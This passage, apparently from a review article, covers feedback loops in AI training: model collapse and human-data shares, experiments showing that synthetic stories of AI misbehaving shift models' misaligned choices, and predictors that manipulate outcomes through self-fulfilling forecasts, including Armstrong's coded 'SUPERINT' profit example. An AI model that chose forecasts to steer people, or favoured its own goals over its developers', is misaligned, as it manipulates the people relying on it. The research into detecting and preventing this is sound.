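Collapse is certain only if no human text enters the loop. Hardt applied his stable-signal approach here, with human text as the signal. Suppose a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. If the training set is large enough that sampling noise is negligible, each round multiplies the model's distance from the human distribution by λ. With 10% human text, the distance falls below a tenth of its starting value after 22 rounds.

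This holds from any starting point, including a collapsed model. In Hardt's model, collapse is irreversible only while no human text enters the loop, although Xie and Hu write that researchers generally consider it irreversible.

The error still shrinks to zero if the human share falls towards zero, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after 99 rounds is a hundredth of its initial size. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size.

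Developers may also keep all their old data, including generated text. In Hardt's analysis, this makes the correction much slower because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool than the last. If 10% of every addition is human text, the error is proportional to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) include sampling noise, which Hardt's result leaves out, and find the same kind of condition. Their learner estimates the mean and spread of a normal distribution from a growing pool of real and generated data, and can't tell which is which. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when the fresh real data's share of the whole pool, summed over all rounds, is infinite. Any fixed percentage of real data in each batch is enough.

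Convergence can still take very long. The initial error shrinks more slowly when each batch contains less real data, while the error from sampling noise shrinks at the usual rate for averages. When less than half of each batch is generated, the initial error shrinks fast enough for the mean to converge at the best possible rate. Above one half, the initial error dominates, and with 90% generated data it shrinks as slowly as in Hardt's example. Turgeman and Tirer report that experiments with an image generator agreed with the theory.

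Keeping old data also limits the damage when no new real data arrive. A pool that grows only by the model's own output is a Pólya urn. If it starts with 100 human examples of the two words, split 80 to 20, the share of the first word settles at a random value with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, and neither word dies out. For the normal distribution, Turgeman and Tirer prove that the expected squared error of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its value after the first batch of real data.

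Other recent work is less reassuring. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that the loop needs more human data than earlier work implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that one systematic source of error is enough to make image-type generators drift from the true distribution, even when they receive fresh data in every round.

Systematic error explains much of the difference, because Turgeman and Tirer's learner fits a normal distribution to data that really are normal. Suppose instead that every round of training adds a small bias b, always in the same direction. The error e then settles where e = λe + b, which gives

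e = b/(1 − λ).

If each round of training makes a certain phrase half a percentage point too common, the phrase ends up one point too common when humans wrote half the data and five points too common when they wrote a tenth. As the human share approaches zero, the bias builds up until something else limits it, which is how iterated learning comes to reflect the learner's expectations more than the original evidence.

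### Filters that add information

Developers can also select which generated text the next model trains on. Guo and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two small models from 2023, over ten generations. Each generation started from the same base model and trained on text from the previous generation, so only the data carried changes forward. They compared keeping all of the text, keeping a random 70%, and keeping the 70% that a larger model scored highest for answering questions, staying consistent and surviving summarisation.

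Guo and colleagues measured compositionality, or how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It also rose and then fell when they started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, so the early rise wasn't just the removal of irregularities. In their explanation, repeated learning favours simple patterns, which at first makes language more systematic, but without pressure to communicate, the simplification continues until useful distinctions disappear.

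Filtering by score sustained compositionality, but random filtering, which gives the learner no new information, did not. A score provides some information about how well the text works. But the scores came from another language model, whose biases could accumulate over generations just as the learner's own bias does. The researchers repeated the check with an evaluator from a different model family and still found the effect. This rules out a bias specific to the first evaluator as the explanation, but not one that both evaluators share.

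### Text that tells models how AI behaves

A model can also learn from what people write about AI. If the training text mostly portrays AI systems as deceptive or power-seeking, a model told to act as an AI may behave that way. Alex Turner described this worry in 2025 as self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Others trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly or well when the stakes were high. The researchers added these documents either throughout training, where they made up about 1% of the text, or only in an extra final stage.

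The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. One choice was whether its successor would be loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. They repeated the test after post-training, the stage that uses example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

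| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good examples added at the end | 1% | 9% |

Good examples helped far more than removing discussion of AI, and most of the benefit survived post-training. Bad examples had a lasting effect only when they came late. The model that saw bad examples throughout training ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, but they don't have a clear explanation.

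For each of 2,671 test questions, the researchers generated nearly 3,000 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and made the good choice, and about as many in which it made the bad one. These documents were so close to the test that a model could have learned which answer to give without forming any general expectation about AI. To check this, the researchers held back another 1,503 questions. Before post-training, good examples throughout training cut misaligned choices on these questions from 40% to 6%, so their effect generalised. Bad examples throughout training left the rate at 40%, though bad examples at the end raised it to 68%.

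Other results suggest that the effect is narrow. Stories about kind and loyal AI characters worked much less well than the targeted documents, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted documents' resemblance to the test may be the main reason. The good examples also made little difference to broad personality traits. The model trained on little text about AI gave answers closer to chance on a personality test, so it may have made fewer misaligned choices partly because it knew less about how an AI is supposed to behave.

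Most versions were trained only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well in a long task. Post-training alone may also be able to achieve as much. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size that did not train on these documents, made misaligned choices 8% of the time with the same prompt. Its training differed in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a model can reach a low rate without the added documents.

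### If the loop closed

Tice and colleagues changed the training text and measured the model's behaviour. In a full loop, that behaviour would also have to change what people and models write about AI, and the next model would have to be trained on that writing. The experiment doesn't show how strongly a model's behaviour affects later training text, and it is unclear whether the full loop would correct or reinforce itself. Bad examples throughout training led to better behaviour after post-training, which would make the loop correct itself, while bad examples at the end of training would make it reinforce itself.

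A reinforcing loop could have several equilibria. As an invented example, let x be the share of passages about AI in which the AI behaves well. Human writers supply a tenth of the passages, half of them favourable. The current model writes the rest at a temperature of 0.8, which exaggerates whichever portrayal is more common. The next share is

f(x) = 0.05 + 0.9 × x^1.25/(x^1.25 + (1 − x)^1.25).

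This response function has fixed points at about 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. The middle one repels and the other two attract. The equilibrium at 0.12 is bad if good portrayals lead to good behaviour.

The bad equilibrium depends on the learner's bias. At a temperature of one, the model would reproduce the existing mix, the response would be a straight line, and the only equilibrium would be 0.5. More outside data would also leave only one equilibrium, because f would be too flat for others if human writers supplied at least a fifth of the passages. But human text pulls the loop towards whatever its writers portray, so more of it would make the outcome worse if nine in ten of their passages showed AI behaving badly.

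A filter can remove the bad equilibrium without any extra human text. If the developer rejects a fifth of the model's unfavourable passages and generates replacements that pass the same filter, the only equilibrium is about 0.91. Rejecting only a tenth leaves a bad equilibrium at about 0.16, and rejecting passages at random changes nothing. If the filter mistakenly rejected a fifth of the favourable passages instead, the only equilibrium would be about 0.09.

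## Predictors that take their own influence into account

The learners so far moved their forecasts towards whatever happened, and none compared the scores that different forecasts would earn once announced. A lender that did so would announce that nobody will default, which scores better than any of its three fixed points and happens to be good for the borrowers. But for the second group of borrowers, with the mirror-image response function, the best-scoring forecast is that everyone will default, and 96.4% of them default after it is announced.

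### Scoring rules under influence

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome always expects a higher score from announcing what they believe than from announcing anything else. One such rule gives 1 − (y − p)² for a forecast p, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability q, the expected score is

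1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The first penalty is for inaccuracy, and the second grows as the event becomes less predictable. When q doesn't depend on the forecast, the forecaster can only reduce the first penalty, and does so by announcing q. When the forecast changes q, the forecaster can also reduce the second by pushing q towards 0 or 1.

Suppose a newspaper announces that a candidate will win with probability p, and the true probability is then f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p. The only fixed point is 0.7, where the expected score is 0.79. If the newspaper announces 0.8 instead, the true probability rises to 0.725 and the expected score to 0.795, although the forecast is now 7.5 points too high. A small exaggeration costs almost nothing, because the penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the error, while the gain in predictability is proportional to the exaggeration. Setting the derivative of the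 expected score to zero gives the best forecast:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2).

The forecast is therefore accurate only if it has no influence at that point or is exactly one half.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, it constructs a response function whose only fixed point is that probability and whose slope is below one, but for which a different forecast earns a higher score. Influence this weak guarantees that retraining has only one resting state, but not that a score-maximising forecaster will announce it. The paper also proves that if the response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best forecast has probability zero of being a fixed point between 0 and 1.

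Weak influence limits the error. If the slope is never more than L, the formula puts the best-scoring forecast within L/2 of the true probability, which is 12.5 percentage points for the newspaper. If the fixed point were 5/6, the newspaper would reach this limit, scoring best by announcing a 100% chance of victory for a candidate whose true chance was 87.5%. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, limits the error to about 0.22L. Under this score and with the original fixed point of 0.7, the newspaper would do best to announce 77% when the true probability is 72%.

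In simulations with two outcomes and straight-line responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found that the largest errors matched the bounds for slopes up to one half. They also generated random responses with five outcomes. Across the 948 usable cases, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth averaged 0.10, and in a quarter of them it was above 0.138. A distance of 0.10 is roughly what results from overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. These were toy examples, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be in a real market or election.

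With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the slope can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules whose penalty for a small error grows exponentially with the forecast. To keep the newspaper within one point of the truth, such a rule must penalize a small error near 75% about 270,000 times as much as the same error near 25%. They prove that any rule with this kind of guarantee needs exponentially unequal penalties, so a model trained on it might predict badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

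These special rules also favour some fixed points over others. Using one that keeps it within a percentage point of the truth, the lender announces a default rate of about 91% if it applies the rule to defaults, but about 8% if it applies the rule to repayments.

### Training that ignores influence

When a forecast p changes slightly, the expected score changes at the rate

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1).

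The first term comes from accuracy and the second from influence. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes uses only the first, because a recorded outcome stays the same when the program changes its forecast slightly. Programmers can also remove the second term with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when calculating how to improve the model.

Without the second term, the change is zero only where f(p) = p. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) proves that such training comes to rest only at fixed points, and that with small steps it converges to any fixed point where the slope of f is below one, if it starts nearby. The newspaper would settle at 70%. The lender would settle at 0.1 or 0.9, depending on its starting forecast and its training procedure, and noise could later move it.

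Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than maximising the score, because the forecasts end up accurate and the program doesn't select a fixed point to serve a goal. But nothing in the procedure favours a good fixed point. They recommend the procedure when the only fixed point is safe, or when a randomly chosen one probably would be. They add that the safest predictors would forecast only things they can't influence.

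A prediction market can have a similar effect if each trader supplies only a small share of its money. When a trader who supplies 1% of the money changes their forecast, the market forecast moves by only a hundredth as much. In the newspaper example, such a trader would gain nothing by misstating the truth by more than an eighth of a point.

Other training methods bring the influence term back. A Q-learning lender would try many forecasts, record the average score that followed each, and find that a forecast of 0 scores best. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a search over training settings can also bring the term back, even if every training run leaves it out.

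For example, suppose a developer trains several lenders for the second group of borrowers. Some have a strong penalty that keeps their default forecasts close to zero, some have one that keeps their repayment forecasts close to zero, and some have no penalty. The developer deploys them all and keeps the most accurate. The expected squared error is 0.09 for the lenders without a penalty, about 0.054 for those that forecast almost no defaults, and about 0.036 for those that forecast almost no repayments. The developer therefore keeps a lender that drives about 96% of its borrowers to default, even though no lender compared forecasts by their effects during training.

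*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) adds competition between companies to the list of selection pressures that could have this effect. A model trained on historical data, where its predictions could not affect outcomes, might also learn to search for high-scoring predictions and keep doing so once its predictions can affect outcomes. It is unclear how likely this is.

### How bad a self-confirming prediction can be

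In *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the recipient to predict the gift. The donor then gives £1 less than predicted, with a minimum of £0, so the only accurate prediction is £0. If the donor instead gives £1 more than predicted, with a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque doesn't affect the accurate prediction, but a wider range of possible gifts makes it more extreme. In this sense a self-confirming prediction can be arbitrarily bad, even if the outcome is never more than £1 from the prediction.

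The recipient can reach the bad result without any search. Suppose the recipient meets one such donor after another, starts by predicting £1,000,000, and then always predicts the last gift. The prediction falls to £0 after a million donors. If the recipient instead predicted the average of all past gifts, the prediction would fall by only about £14 over the same period, because each new gift moves the average less than the one before.

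Armstrong admits that real donors rarely behave like this. He is more worried about predictions that suggest a new course of action. If an AI system predicts that a company with a profit of $100,000 will make nothing next year, the owner may close it. If it predicts $10 million, the owner may cancel every project except one huge gamble, which succeeds because it gets all the money. In his strangest example, the system predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits spell "SUPERINT" when read as letters of the alphabet, a hint to build a superintelligence that would produce that profit.

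In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the makers of a powerful prediction program argue over whether it will produce self-fulfilling prophecies. One engineer objects that the program doesn't treat its prediction and the predicted event as separate things, so it can't weigh how one would affect the other. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the program will deliberately choose its prophecies. But it doesn't show that the program will avoid bad ones, because the lender reached 0.9 without any concept of its own influence.

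Drift alone can bring a predictor to a bad fixed point, but it doesn't favour bad fixed points as such. A systematic tendency towards predictable outcomes usually requires the predictor, or a developer choosing among predictors, to compare scores. Noise can produce a weaker tendency of this kind, since a learner with a constant step size may stay longer where its data vary less.

To find Armstrong's coded profit forecast, a program would need a detailed model of its readers and a way to search through predictions it has never made. Retraining on actual profits would keep the forecast near $100,000, and trying forecasts at random would almost never find the one number that works. Armstrong fears that a program could develop these abilities gradually, by first learning that ordinary forecasts such as zero profit tend to come true. Under a stop-gradient, training would reinforce a forecast of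 zero once the program had made it, but it would also reinforce any other attracting fixed point. The program would become steadily more manipulative only if something also rewarded it for choosing the forecasts that score best.

Preventing a program from modelling itself may not stop such a search. The program could learn that the forecasts on a certain screen usually come true, and then predict events by working out what the screen will show, without representing those forecasts as its own.

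### Training on forecasts that nobody saw

A counterfactual oracle, a design by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, breaks the loop between forecast and outcome. The system erases randomly chosen forecasts before anyone can read them, and it trains only on the outcomes in those cases.

Suppose the lender hides its forecast for 10% of loans and charges those borrowers a standard interest rate, the one it normally sets after a forecast of 0.2. Of these borrowers, 18.6% default. The hidden forecasts can't affect this figure, so the response function for training is a flat line. The lender therefore learns to forecast 18.6% from any starting point, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

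However, the forecast becomes slightly wrong once the lender uses it. If the lender prices its other loans by a forecast of 18.6%, only 17.3% of those borrowers default. The result also depends heavily on the standard rate. If the lender chose the rate that goes with a forecast of 50%, it would learn a forecast of 51.6%, and 53.5% of its other borrowers would default.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer gives the probability of an event if nobody reads the answer, a condition that is false once the person who asked has read it. This matters less when the answer serves as a warning. A doctor deciding whether to change a patient's care can use the patient's risk of death under ordinary care.

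Hiding forecasts can also do harm, because some patients would miss extra treatment while the hospital collected its training data. Learning is slower too, since only the hidden forecasts provide data. If two lenders share borrowers and each independently hides 10% of its forecasts, both forecasts are hidden only 1% of the time. The rest of each lender's training data still reflects the other's published forecasts, so the two could influence each other.

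### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and 20% with it. No prediction is accurate for these patients, so ordinary training keeps moving the prediction back and forth across the 70% line. The prediction with the best score is exactly 70%. The unit then gives no extra care, and 90% of these patients die.

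The unit could instead ask for two predictions of the risk, one if it gives extra care and one if it doesn't. If a predictor answers truthfully, the unit gives the care, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.16. If it falsely predicts a 95% risk with extra care, the unit withholds the care, so the false prediction goes untested and the expected error is only 0.09. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable for a single predictor if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

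Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors. Each receives its own score minus the other's, and the unit believes the more favourable prediction for each option. Suppose both predict a 95% risk with extra care. If one switches to the true figure of 20%, the unit gives the care. The accurate predictor then has an expected squared error of 0.16, compared with about 0.72 for the other, and it gains the difference. When the predictors agree, steering the unit towards a more predictable option raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from it.

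Hudson proves that under a certain kind of zero-sum scoring, the decision-maker in every equilibrium takes the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this, so developers are unlikely to get the guarantee by accident.

In toy experiments with eight possible actions, Hudson deliberately gave models an incentive to manipulate during training. Without competition, the models predicted the results of the chosen action very accurately, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster than training that only stopped rewarding it.

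The proof assumes that all predictors have the same information. If just one predictor knew what happens without extra care, it could gain by steering the unit towards that option, because its rival would predict badly there. Predictions about options the unit doesn't take can also remain wrong, but the unit can get accurate predictions by choosing at random among the options it finds acceptable.

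Competition can reveal only what the predictors know. If nobody has ever made a cheap loan, two competing forecasters may be as wrong about such loans as the lender at 0.9.

### Answering with a set

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events and tries to remove the predictor's choice among fixed points. The predictor reports a set of probabilities instead of a single probability. Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that can result when people adopt some part of the set and act on that part. There may be several such sets, and the predictor must report the smallest.

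The predictor builds a set of probabilities, starting with the one that would result if it gave no answer. It then adds the probabilities that would result from every answer it could build from the values in the set, along with any limits those values approach, and repeats this until the set stops growing. A larger set never leads to fewer possible reactions, so the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that the process has a smallest fixed point.

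The answer has a simple form under three conditions: it must be an interval, the response function must be continuous and never decrease, and announcing a range must never lead to an outcome that no single value in the range would produce. The interval then runs from the outcome without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. For the lender, the answer is 10% to 30% if 30% of borrowers would default without a forecast, and 50% to 90% if 50% would.

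The rule leaves the predictor nothing to choose, but it doesn't avoid the bad equilibrium. The answer reaches down to 10% from a baseline of 39%, and up to 90% from a baseline of 41%. Heitzig defends leaving out the other equilibria by arguing that people who start from the baseline won't reach them. He also offers an even-handed version that includes every self-consistent single forecast. For the lender, this version gives 10% to 90% from either baseline, a range too wide to help much in setting an interest rate.

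Without the restriction to intervals, the answer can be hard to use. In Heitzig's example of a startup, the baseline success rate is 40%, and forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be self-fulfilling. Because the founder reacts to ambiguity, the smallest set covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%, and excludes the optimistic forecasts of 80% and 90%.

The method also requires the predictor to know how people would react to answers it never gives. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this when it can observe only the outcome that follows the answer it publishes.
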